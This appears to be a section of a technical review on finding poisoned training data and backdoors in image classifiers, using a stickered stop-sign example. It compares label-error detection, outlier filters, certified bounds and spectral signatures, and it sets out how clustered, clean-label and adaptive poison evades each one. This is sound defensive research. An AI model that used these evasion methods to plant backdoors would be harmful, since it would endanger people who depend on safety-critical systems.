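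The more serious limit is that the attacker can choose a trigger not on the list. If developers add stickers, graffiti and tape, the attacker could use a particular pattern of bolts on the sign or a faint wave that no annotator would see.

### Coverage and diversity measures on poisoned data

Few researchers have tested coverage measures directly on poisoned data. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) did so in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, using measures based on neurons, the computing units of a network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold. Usman and colleagues added a white square to 600 of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, so that the trained network classified digits with the square as a 7. They then made test sets of 1,000 images, replacing up to 10% of the images in each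 set with images that had the square.

Neuron coverage hardly changed, and neither did an adaptation of a coverage criterion long used for safety-critical software. Five of the 14 measures and settings rose as the share of triggered images increased. Usman and colleagues consider a rise desirable because a test set that contains the trigger can expose the backdoor. That is reasonable for test data, but a developer who applied the same rule to training data would treat the poison as an improvement.

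Their more detailed counts are more promising. In the clean test set, at most one image pushed any given neuron beyond its normal range. With 100 triggered images in the set, about 65 images did so for at least one neuron. However, the normal range comes from training data, so it may include the unusual values if that data already contains the trigger.

Published tests of this kind are hard to find for combinatorial coverage and for diversity measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of an image. For these measures, the case rests on calculation. One example is the Vendi Score, which *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes as an effective number of distinct elements:

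Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the images, scaled to add up to 1. If a dataset consists of groups of identical images, and the groups have nothing in common, the non-zero λᵢ are the groups' shares of the data. Such a dataset with 100 equal groups scores 100. If poisoned images form one more group with a share of 0.1%, the score rises to about 100.3. The real change would probably be smaller, because a speed-limit sign with a sticker looks much like one without. A developer who noticed the increase would take it as a slight gain in diversity.

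## Experiments on label-error detection and noise-robust training

Label-error detection automatically compares every image with its label, which coverage counts and distribution tests do not do. Unlike manual inspection, it does not depend on a poisoned image happening to be in the sample. It also seems the natural control against dirty-label poison. Noise-robust training is a related approach that leaves the dataset unchanged and tries to keep the model from learning labels that look wrong.

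### Confident learning

The standard method for finding label errors comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, who also released it as a software package called cleanlab. It works as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into parts, called folds, usually four. Train a model on three folds and use it to predict class probabilities for the images in the fourth. Repeat this until every image has probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
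2. For each class j, calculate a threshold tⱼ, which is the average probability of class j over all images labelled j. This allows for classes that the model finds harder than others.
3. Count an image as truly belonging to class j if its probability for j is at least tⱼ. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one. An image whose counted class differs from its label is a suspected error.

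The counts also show which classes annotators confuse. In ImageNet, for example, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile".

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the image's true class. This is a reasonable approximation for many accidental errors, since a leopard is more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub".

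Results on accidental errors vary a lot. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave 40% of the images in CIFAR-10 random wrong labels. Confident learning found 85% of the wrong labels and mistakenly flagged 9% of the correct ones. On photographs of ten dog breeds, it found 91% of the wrong labels but flagged 71% of the correct ones.

Natural errors can be harder to find than artificial ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a human review of 40,000 scanned pages, in which 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label. With its default settings, cleanlab found less than a quarter of these labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those people recognised. Confident learning is useful for deciding which images to review first, but a dataset is not necessarily clean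 because few of its images are flagged.

### Versions A, B and C under confident learning

Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for "stop" and 0.88 for "speed limit", and all four images are labeled "speed limit". The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Image | Probability of "stop" | Probability of "speed limit" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: plain stop sign | 0.96 | 0.01 | Flagged |
| Version B: stickered stop sign, trigger not learned | 0.94 | 0.03 | Flagged |
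| Version B: stickered stop sign, trigger learned | 0.03 | 0.95 | Passes |
| Version C: stickered speed-limit sign | 0.01 | 0.97 | Passes |

The errors in version A are random, so the model does not learn to repeat them from the other folds. In version B, a random division puts about 75 of the 100 poisoned images in the three folds used for training. If 75 are enough to plant the backdoor, the model classifies the remaining 25 as speed-limit signs because of the sticker, and its predictions match the wrong labels. Confident learning may therefore catch a weak attack of this kind but miss a strong one. It does not flag the poisoned images in version C because their labels are correct.

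Version B also breaks the condition in the proof, because the chance that a stop sign is labeled "speed limit" depends on whether it has a sticker.

Abbasi and colleagues recommend confident learning as a way to prioritise suspicious images for human review when the threat is dirty-label backdoors. That advice holds only if the model has not learned the trigger. Zhu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They mixed about 5,000 accidental label errors with 4,500 backdoored images in CIFAR-10 and repeated the test with six dirty-label attacks. Confident learning found only 36% of the bad images on average. More than half of the bad images were accidental errors, so it could have reached 36% without finding any poison, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the two groups separately.

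The label checker SimiFeat, which compares an image's label with those of similar images, did better, finding 75% of the same mixture. Even if it caught every accidental error, it must also have found almost half of the poison.

Developers could improve their chances of catching the poison by putting each supplier's images in a separate fold. If one supplier delivered all the poison in version B, the model used to check those images would never have trained on the trigger. It would probably recognise the stop signs, and confident learning would flag them. This method requires provenance records, and an attacker could evade it by working through several suppliers.

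### The small-loss rule

Noise-robust training often relies on the fact that networks tend to fit typical, correctly labelled samples before they memorise atypical ones. A mislabelled sample therefore usually has a high loss early in training. The small-loss rule keeps the samples with the lowest loss at each step and ignores the rest. Co-Teaching, a well-known version, trains two networks, each of which selects small-loss samples for the other.

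The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the assigned label. Suppose that after a few epochs (passes through the data) a mislabelled stop sign in version A has p = 0.02. Its loss is 3.9, so the rule drops it. A stickered stop sign in version B might already have p = 0.95 and a loss of 0.05, while a correctly labelled stop sign in heavy fog has p = 0.4 and a loss of 0.92. The rule would then drop the foggy sign, which the dataset needs for completeness, before the poisoned one.

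Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how quickly networks learn poisoned samples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. They attribute this to the trigger being an easy feature to learn, because it always appears with the same label, while a network needs many different features to recognise a dog or a truck.

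The loss fell faster for stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates. The three slower attacks included the faint wave pattern that Barni and colleagues used on traffic signs. At the running example's poisoning rate of 0.1%, the network might take longer to learn the sticker, and a small-loss rule could drop some of the poison before it does. These experiments do not show how much that would help.

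Li and colleagues found that deleting the samples with the lowest loss is an ineffective defense, for two reasons. First, some poisoned images still have a high loss. A few attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so they can still succeed if the defender misses that many. Second, many clean images also reach a low loss if training continues long enough.

Anti-Backdoor Learning first widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned samples. Whenever a sample's loss falls below 0.5, the training program pushes it back up. This holds up the loss of clean samples, but the loss of poisoned ones tends to fall below the limit anyway. After 20 epochs, the program sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It then trains the network to move away from those samples' labels while training normally on the rest.

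On German traffic signs, the method reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 99.4% to 7.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.8% to 95.3%. On CIFAR-10, both clean-label backdoors tested succeeded less than 0.1% of the time after the method was applied. The method did worst on the traffic signs against an attack that blended a second picture into the whole image as its trigger. That attack still succeeded 24.6% of the time.

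These are good results, but the main experiments used a poisoning rate of 10%. In the running example, the 1% of images with the lowest loss would be 1,000 images, of which at most 100 could be poisoned. The method also reduced accuracy by about 1.5 points on unpoisoned traffic-sign data. A developer who uses a small-loss rule for accidental errors should not assume it provides any of this protection, because it keeps the samples that Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to unlearn.

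### Label flipping, neighbours and certificates

Early research on label flipping used support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends on only some of the training samples. An attacker who carefully chooses which labels to flip can move that boundary further than the same number of random errors would. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) cites later work on classifiers for malware, web addresses and human activities, and a defence that compares each label with those of neighbouring samples.

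Nearest-neighbour relabelling is a simple form of this defence. For each image, a program finds the k most similar images in the dataset and, if most of them share a different label, gives the image that label. A plain stop sign labelled "speed limit" would probably have nine or ten "stop" signs among its ten nearest neighbours, so the program would correct its label to "stop".

Whether this works on version B depends on how the program measures similarity. If it compares whole signs, a stickered stop sign is close to the 900 ordinary stop signs, and the program corrects its label. If the sticker dominates the comparison, the nearest neighbours are other poisoned images with the same wrong label, so the program leaves the label unchanged.

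Researchers have also produced certificates, which are proofs that flipping any r or fewer labels would not change a particular prediction. Suppose a classifier labels a new image by a vote among its 20 nearest neighbours, of which 14 are labelled "stop" and six "speed limit". Each flip can narrow the gap of eight votes by two, so an attacker needs four flips even to produce a tie. The prediction is therefore certified against any three flips, provided that the measure of similarity does not depend on the labels. Dey and Islam note that exact certificates now exist for some neural networks too. A certificate that covers only labels does not apply to version B, where the attacker also changes the images. A guarantee against three flips also gives little assurance against an attack that uses hundreds.

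### FLIP

FLIP, the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, needs hundreds of changed labels. The table shows how its success against one network depended on how many of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels they changed. They wanted the network to classify trucks as deer when the trigger was present.

| Labels flipped | Poisoning rate | Wave pattern | Patches in the corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
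| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

When Jha and colleagues chose the images at random instead and flipped 1,500 labels, the wave pattern had a success rate of only 23.0%. Flipping 5,000 random labels raised the rate to 94.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 83%, which a developer would notice.

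FLIP was less effective when the attacker knew less or the developer trained differently. When the attacker had access to only a fifth of the training images, 1,500 flipped labels gave a success rate of 21.8%. When the developer retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network, the same number gave about 40%. The second case is closer to current practice, because developers often start from a pretrained model.

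Jha and colleagues tested three defences that look for poison in a trained network's internal representations. Two mostly failed against the wave pattern and the corner patches. The third, SPECTRE, reduced the wave pattern's success rate to 1.3% at 1,000 flips. None of the three was an ordinary label-cleaning tool, so the experiment does not show how well such tools would work.

### Label-cleaning tools on poisoned labels

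Dey and Islam tested in 2026 whether data-cleaning methods catch deliberately poisoned labels. They used FLIP to flip 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, cleaned the dataset with various methods, and retrained the network on what was left. They repeated this for four pairs of classes.

The first experiment tested how the choice of model affects a neighbour-based check. Performance was measured by AUC, here the probability that a flipped label gets a higher suspicion score than a correct one. For the attack that changed "dog" labels to "cat", the AUC was 0.546, barely better than guessing, when the check used a network trained on the poisoned labels. It was 0.967 with DINOv2, a public model trained on images without labels, and 0.995 with the original type of network trained on clean labels. The check was the same each time, so the poor first result came from using a network that had already fitted the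 wrong labels.

Dey and Islam then compared several methods, including confident learning, using DINOv2 embeddings of the images. Every method deleted the same number of images, about 3,000 for the first pair of classes and 2,700 for the second.

| Cleaning method | Attack success, truck to deer | Attack success, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
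| Neighbour check | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.2% | 25.7% |

The last method checks whether an image is closer to the average image of some other class than to the average of its own. It practically eliminated the attack on trucks, and clean accuracy recovered to about 92%, close to that of a network trained on clean labels. Dogs and cats are harder to tell apart, and even a network trained on clean labels classifies 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats.

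Confident learning reduced both attacks but left a backdoor that an attacker could still use. Its AUC on the dog and cat labels was 0.959, slightly higher than the 0.951 for the comparison with class averages, but the remaining attack success was more than twice as high. The AUC covers the whole ranking, whereas a developer deletes only the images at the top. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence for a safety case unless someone has also retrained the model and measured the remaining attack success.

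Filtering by loss was much more wasteful. Deleting enough of the highest-loss images to catch 90% of the flipped labels would also delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack.

The ranking of the methods changed when the attacker knew which check to expect. Under an adaptive attack on the comparison with class averages, that check found only 1.4% of the flipped labels, while the neighbour check still found 58.5% of them. However, avoiding the checks also weakened the attack. In the dog and cat experiments, the adaptive attacks succeeded against the retrained networks only 14% to 24% of the time. For trucks and deer, an attacker who had to stay below the neighbour check's usual threshold succeeded 0.2% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a data-quality control can restrict an attacker who knows about it, though Dey and Islam point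 out that their adaptive attacker was limited and that a better one might do more.

The experiments used one set of small images and one working trigger, and DINOv2 already recognises the CIFAR-10 classes very well. Stop signs and speed-limit signs differ in shape and colour, so that pair is probably more like trucks and deer. Signs for two different speed limits, such as 30 and 80, would be more like dogs and cats.

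### Checking labels with a multimodal model

The Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC) of Zhu and colleagues also avoids using a model trained on the suspect data. A language model first writes questions based on the label. For "airplane", it might ask whether the object is designed to fly. A multimodal model, which takes both images and text, then answers the questions from the image. VDC removes the image if fewer than half of the answers fit the label.

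On CIFAR-10, VDC found 99.9% of the poisoned images from six attacks and wrongly flagged 2.75% of the clean ones. Retraining on the cleaned data reduced the average attack success rate from 98.0% to 1.6%. On the mixture of poison and accidental errors, VDC found 99.4%, compared with 36% for confident learning. It also found over 91% of the wrong labels in every test with accidental errors alone. Lowering the poisoning rate to 0.9% made almost no difference, as one would expect, since VDC judges each image separately.

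For version B, a suitable question would be whether the sign shows a number. The multimodal model has never learned the attacker's intended meaning for the sticker, so it should answer that the sign reads "stop", and VDC would flag the image. At the same false-alarm rate, VDC would also flag about 2,750 clean images in the running example. People could review that many and would see the same yellow sticker on roughly one in every 28 flagged images.

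VDC does not work on clean-label poison, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it on Barni and colleagues' wave pattern, which was originally a clean-label attack, but they changed the labels of those images too. In version C, every answer about a stickered speed-limit sign would fit its label. VDC uses models from 2023, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes about what a picture shows, but VDC would still miss clean-label poison.

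### DataSifter

DataSifter can find some clean-label poison because it is designed to find any data that makes a model worse, rather than wrong labels. *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. DataSifter draws thousands of random subsets of the training data, trains a small model on each, and measures its accuracy on a trusted validation set. A second model learns to predict this accuracy from the contents of a subset. DataSifter then uses those predictions to select the most useful images and treats the rest as suspects.

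Wang and colleagues tested it on both accidental and deliberate defects, always with 300 clean validation samples:

- **Backdoors.** They poisoned 20% of a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. To find 90% of the poison, DataSifter needed to inspect 51% fewer images than competing methods.
- **Clean-label targeted poison.** They altered 50 pictures of cats in a set of 500 so that a network would confuse them with one particular frog. DataSifter reached 90% after inspecting 75% fewer images than its competitors.
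- **Wrong labels.** They flipped 15% of the labels in a set of emails sorted into spam and ordinary mail. Other methods found more of the errors, but models trained on DataSifter's selection were about as accurate as the best.

So a single data-quality method can handle both kinds of defect, and in these tests DataSifter compared better with its competitors on poison than on wrong labels. But the datasets were tiny, and the poisoning rates were between 10% and 20%. Sampling the subsets from only 1,000 images took Wang and colleagues up to five hours.

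Version C would be much harder for it to catch. The 100 stickered speed-limit signs still help a model recognise speed-limit signs, so removing them would not improve its accuracy on ordinary images. With 300 validation images, one changed answer shifts measured accuracy by a third of a percentage point, which is probably more than the poison would shift it. The poison would lower accuracy noticeably only if the validation set included stickered stop signs.

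## Experiments on outlier removal

Before training, outlier removal deletes samples that are unlike the rest of the data. Engineers use it to remove faulty sensor readings and blurred images, and EASA includes outlier management among the cleaning steps under DM-04. As a defence against poisoning, it assumes that a sample must differ from the clean data to change the model much. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) warns that attackers can break this assumption by placing poisoned samples near one another or designing them to evade detection.

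### Five common filters

A filter gives each sample an anomaly score and deletes those with the highest scores, such as the top 5% of each class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. In the formulas below, x is the list of numbers that describes a sample, such as its pixel values, y is its label, and μ_y is the centre of its class (the average of all samples with that label).

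- **Distance to the class centre:** ‖x − μ_y‖. This filter deletes samples that are far from the average of their class.
- **Slab:** |(μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − μ_y)|. It measures distance only along the line between the two class centres and ignores all other differences.
- **Training loss:** L(x, y, θ), where θ comes from training on the unfiltered data. It deletes samples that the model fits badly, much like the small-loss rule.
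- **Singular-value decomposition (SVD):** ‖x − VVᵀx‖, where V contains the main directions in which the data vary. The score is the part of the sample that these directions cannot reproduce. Later detectors, such as spectral signatures, apply similar mathematics to features inside a trained network.
- **Nearest neighbours:** the distance from x to its k-th nearest sample. Koh and colleagues used k = 5.

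The slab filter should do well on version B of the running example if x captures the shape and colour of the signs. The 100 stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" would then be close to the centre of the stop signs, which would give them high scores. Deleting 5% of the 5,100 images labelled "speed limit" removes 255, enough to include all 100. The stickered signs in version C are close to the centre of their own class, so the slab filter does not give them unusually high scores.

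### Attacks that ignore the filter

Filters work well against attackers who do not plan for them. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested several filters on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They chose poisoned samples only for the damage they would do. A poisoned sample far from the clean data can shift the boundary more, so the chosen samples tended to be extreme and easy for the filters to find.

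The table shows the share of test samples that the classifier got wrong, with a nearest-neighbour filter set to keep about 99% of genuine samples.

| Task | Clean data, no filter | 20% poison, no filter | 20% poison, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or ordinary email | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

The filter was less useful against label flipping. When 20% of the samples in the email data had flipped labels, the filter reduced the error from 18.0% to 14.9%. Label flipping did less damage than the unrestricted attack, but the flipped samples were harder to tell apart from the rest because they were still real emails. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection.

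Paudice and colleagues fitted these filters to a separate set of trusted samples, an advantage that many developers lack. Such a set has to be very clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite tests in which five defences that rely on trusted data all failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned.

### A guarantee and its conditions

A filter that stops known attacks may still fail against a better one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated an approximate limit on the damage any attack could do after a filter removes the outliers. They combined the class-centre and slab filters and considered attackers who want to raise the average error.

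Let ε be the number of poisoned samples per clean sample. For any model θ, the limit is

U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss on any sample that could pass the filter)

For any poison the attacker chooses, the combined loss of θ on the clean and poisoned data is at most U(θ). Training minimizes this combined loss, so the trained model's combined loss, and therefore its loss on the clean data alone, is also at most U(θ).

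Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.02, and the worst sample that can pass the filter has a loss of 0.2. With 30 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, the limit on average loss is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Under the loss function Steinhardt and colleagues used, every misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate cannot exceed about 8%.

With that much poison, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated upper limits on the error of 7% for telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 and 10% for Dogfish, a set of photographs of dogs and fish. No attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either. The text dataset IMDB, whose reviews the model sorts into positive and negative, was much easier to attack. Three poisoned samples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the many irrelevant words in the reviews, which give an attacker more ways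 to build a damaging sample that passes the filter.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The clean training data must be similar enough to the test data that the loss on one predicts the loss on the other.
- The clean samples that the filter deletes must have little effect on the model.
- The loss must be convex in the model's parameters, which ensures that training can find the lowest value. This excludes ordinary neural networks.
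- The calculation needs the clean dataset, so developers can use it to compare filters at the design stage but not to certify a dataset they already suspect.

The figures of 7% and 10% also depend on the filter using the true class centres. A real filter has to estimate them from data that may include poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that estimates the centres, using 30 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones, the poison moved the estimates and the error on the handwritten digits rose to 40%. With at most five poisoned samples per 100 clean ones, they could still certify that both image datasets were resilient.

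The guarantee's most important limitation for a road-sign detector is that it covers only average error on ordinary inputs. A backdoor barely changes that average, so a model could stay within the guaranteed bound and still misread every stop sign with a sticker on it.

### A far point and a tight cluster

A small example shows how poison can pass a filter that catches an accidental outlier. Suppose two numbers describe each image labelled "speed limit". Nine clean images form a grid centred on (0, 0), with each coordinate equal to −1, 0 or 1. A damaged image lies at (6, 0). An attacker adds four images at (0, 4), (0.1, 4), (0, 4.1) and (0.1, 4.1).

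One filter measures the distance to the third-nearest image, and another measures the distance to the centre of the clean images. Both delete any image with a score above 2.

| Image | Distance to third-nearest image | Distance to clean centre |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image at a corner of the grid | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Damaged image | 5.10 | 6.00 |
| One poisoned image on its own at (0, 4) | 3.16 | 4.00 |
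| Each of the four poisoned images together | 0.14 | 4.0 to 4.1 |

The neighbour filter deletes the damaged image but keeps the cluster of four poisoned images. It would have deleted a single poisoned image, but the four together have the lowest outlier scores in the dataset because each has three very close neighbours.

The centre filter also deletes the cluster if it is given the true centre. If it estimates the centre from all 14 images, the estimate moves to about (0.44, 1.16). The poisoned images' scores then fall to about 2.9, while the score of the farthest clean image rises to 2.6. Only a threshold in the narrow gap between those scores removes the poison without removing clean images.

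An attacker who knows that the threshold is 2 and that the filter uses the true centre can move the cluster to around (0, 1.8), where it passes both filters. The poison probably does less damage there because it is closer to the clean images.

### Attacks designed to pass all five filters

Koh and colleagues placed poisoned samples close together, which makes them look normal to the neighbour filter. Clustering also helps the samples evade the SVD and loss filters, because a group of similar samples can influence the main directions of the data and makes the model more likely to fit them. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, copies of just two poisoned samples, one in each class, can affect a two-class linear model as much as a varied set, so clustering does not weaken the attack. Deleting exact duplicates would not solve the problem, since an attacker can make the copies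 slightly different.

The class-centre and slab filters are harder to evade this way because a few per cent of poisoned data hardly changes a class average. For these filters, Koh and colleagues searched for the most damaging samples that would still pass.

The researchers added three poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, and each filter deleted 5% of every class. They ran each filter separately and judged an attack by its result against the filter that limited it most. The table shows the test errors before and after the attack.

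| Dataset | Training samples | Error on clean data | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1 or 7) | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam or ordinary email) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| MNIST (all ten digits) | 60,000 | 7.5% | 13.7% |

For the ten digits, they report results against only the class-centre and loss filters.

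Some filters were weaker than others. The class-centre filter was essential because it limited how far a poisoned sample could be from the clean data. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points, while the neighbour and SVD filters added almost nothing. The loss filter did much better when the attacker misjudged how the developer would train the model, for example by assuming the wrong loss function. Keeping the training settings secret might therefore help a little, but it would be unwise for a safety case to depend on it.

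A developer who tested the filters only against older attacks would have greatly overestimated their protection. Against the loss filter on Enron, an earlier version of one of the three attacks produced only 10.0% error, while the improved version produced 23.7% in the same experiments.

The experiments favour the attacker in some ways, because Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training method. They used linear models, and the attacks raised the overall error. Ordinary validation on clean data would probably reveal an error of 24%. A person might also notice the poisoned emails, because the attack chose word counts that need not form a grammatical sentence. Koh and colleagues note that clean-label samples may fool a human reviewer but still be statistical outliers. Using human review and a filter together should therefore leave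 the attacker fewer options than either alone.

They conclude that anomaly detectors suit anomalies that arise independently of each other, such as natural noise, but that a defence against poisoning must account for coordinated samples. They also doubt that better outlier detectors would be enough, because even a perfect model of the clean data cannot always prevent an attacker from distorting the dataset's statistics with realistic-looking samples.

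### Backdoor images among ordinary ones

In 2017, Chen and colleagues tested an outlier filter on face-recognition data in which they had planted backdoors. The filter deleted the 5% of images farthest from the average of the whole training set. It removed none of the poisoned images in either of the two attacks they tried, one of which used the faint sunglasses. On a set of 600,000 images, it would have deleted about 30,000 clean ones.

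Chen and colleagues used a crude filter, with one centre for all 1,283 people instead of one for each. But a filter with separate centres could fail for a similar reason if it compares pixels. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. A sticker that changes 20 pixels by 0.5 moves the image by √(20 × 0.5²) ≈ 2.2, while slightly darker light that lowers every pixel by 0.1 moves it by √(1,000 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.2. The filter can therefore rate a slightly darker photograph as more anomalous than one with a sticker.

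Clean-label samples are especially hard to separate from legitimate data because attackers make them by slightly changing genuine images of the class. Abbasi and colleagues describe such poisons as lying on or near the legitimate data, where basic spectral filters also miss them.

*Witches' Brew* (2020) measured how well an outlier filter finds clean-label poison intended to make a network misclassify chosen images. The attack altered 2,000 (4%) of the training images in CIFAR-10. The table compares the filter with random deletion, using averages over six attacks.

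| Images deleted | Poisoned images among them, filter | Poisoned images among them, random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 467 | 400 |

The filter was only slightly better than chance. It deleted 1,000 images but left more than 1,500 of the poisoned ones in the dataset.

Chen and colleagues also used clean data in another way, taking a face-recognition network that someone else had trained on presumably clean faces and retraining only its last layer on the poisoned set. This made some attacks harder. The faint sunglasses had needed 57 poisoned images for a success rate above 90%, but now 577 images gave 85% and 1,154 gave 95%. With a pattern of random pixels as the trigger, however, 11 images were enough for a success rate of almost 100%, so an attacker who can choose among triggers could use one that still works.

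### Laser data from vehicles

Outlier filters face a similar difficulty with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and records its surroundings as a cloud of points. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) describe a clean-label backdoor for networks that find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in lidar data. They added a small patch of points to some of the cars in the training data and left the labels unchanged. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the trained network misclassified 73% of the pedestrians and cyclists that carried the patch but performed almost normally on clean scenes.

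Parsons and Li argue that filtering out objects with unusually strong reflections would cause too many false alarms, because ordinary reflective road signs produce similar returns. This is plausible, but they do not support it with a measured detection rate. They also added the patch digitally and have not yet shown that a physical object would have the same effect on a real sensor.

Lidar points are sparse and change with the viewing angle, so clean objects of the same class vary a lot. A filter loose enough to accept a distant, half-hidden car may also accept a car with a few hundred extra points.

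### Deleting rare but genuine cases

Stricter thresholds catch more poison, but they also delete more unusual clean samples, many of which the dataset needs to be complete. Suppose 500 of the developer's 100,000 images show signs in thick fog at night. These images are dark and have little contrast, so they are far from the centre of any class. A filter that deletes 5,000 images could remove all 500 and keep the 100 stickered signs photographed in daylight.

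Average accuracy might not reveal the loss. If foggy nights make up 0.5% of the test images and the error on them rises from 10% to 60%, the overall error rises by only 0.25 percentage points. After filtering, developers would have to recount the images in each part of the ODD and test each part separately.

Paudice and colleagues provide some evidence that strict filters can reduce accuracy even without an attack. On clean handwritten digits, a density-based filter meant to keep 99% of genuine samples raised the error from 3.7% to 4.1%, and one meant to keep 90% raised it to 4.9%. These are averages over an easy two-class task, so they do not measure the effect of filtering on rare driving conditions.

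Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee has the same conflict. It requires that the clean samples the filter deletes have little effect on the model, but developers collect images of foggy nights so that they will affect the model. A filter could meet this condition on average and still remove the images that matter most for safety.

In more recent work, Han and colleagues still say that methods based on outliers tend to delete too much data. They say a defence has to stop the attack, preserve accuracy and discard little data. Their method compares images with a few examples that experts have already verified as clean or poisoned. Against targeted clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. But a developer can use it only after someone has found and verified at least a few poisoned images.

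Developers can reduce the loss by sending flagged images to reviewers instead of deleting them automatically. Reviewers could keep the foggy signs and correct the labels of the stickered stop signs in version B. They would be less reliable at catching subtle clean-label poison. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had small changes and correct labels.

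Another option is to compare images only with others taken in the same conditions, so that the filter judges a foggy image only against other foggy images. This protects images of rare conditions but gives the filter much less data for each comparison. In Hawkins's scheme of 1,728 combinations of conditions, the average combination would contain 58 images. If an attacker put all 100 poisoned images into one combination of that size, the poisoned images would outnumber the clean ones, and the filter might treat the clean ones as outliers.

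Attackers could also exploit a filter to remove useful data, which Koh and colleagues mention but did not test. If a filter always deletes the most unusual 5% of images, adding 1,000 ordinary daylight photographs makes it delete 50 more. All 50 could be rare but genuine images, and the added photographs would not need a trigger or a wrong label.

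## Experiments on detectors built to find poisoned samples

Filters that compare raw images tend to miss a small sticker because ordinary changes in light affect far more pixels. Security researchers have therefore built detectors that use a trained network. Shortly before classifying an image, the network reduces it to a list of numbers called features. A trigger, such as the sticker, should strongly affect these features if it helps the network predict the labels. Each detector relies on an assumption about the features or predictions of poisoned images, and later attacks have broken most of these assumptions.

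### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following method:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the features R(x) of every image.
2. In each class, subtract the average features R̄ from those of each image.
3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred features vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
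5. Delete the images with the highest scores in each class and retrain. The number deleted per class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the developer expects.

The method assumes that the poisoned images in a class form a second group whose average features are far from those of the clean images. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if the distance between the two averages is at least σ√(6/ε), where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. With 10% poison, the proof requires a distance of at least 7.7σ. In version B of the running example, the 100 stickered stop signs make up about 2% of the images labelled "speed limit", and the required distance rises to 17.5σ. The method may also work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't cover them.

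The triggers were a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape. The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class of CIFAR-10 (5% or 10% of that class). In 14 of the 16 main experiments, the detector missed ten poisoned images or fewer. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The detector also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one more varied class. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

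The deletion rule can remove many clean images. A developer who expects at most 100 poisoned images, but doesn't know which class they are in, deletes 150 from every class. With 43 classes of road sign, that removes up to 6,450 images, including every image in any class that has 150 or fewer.

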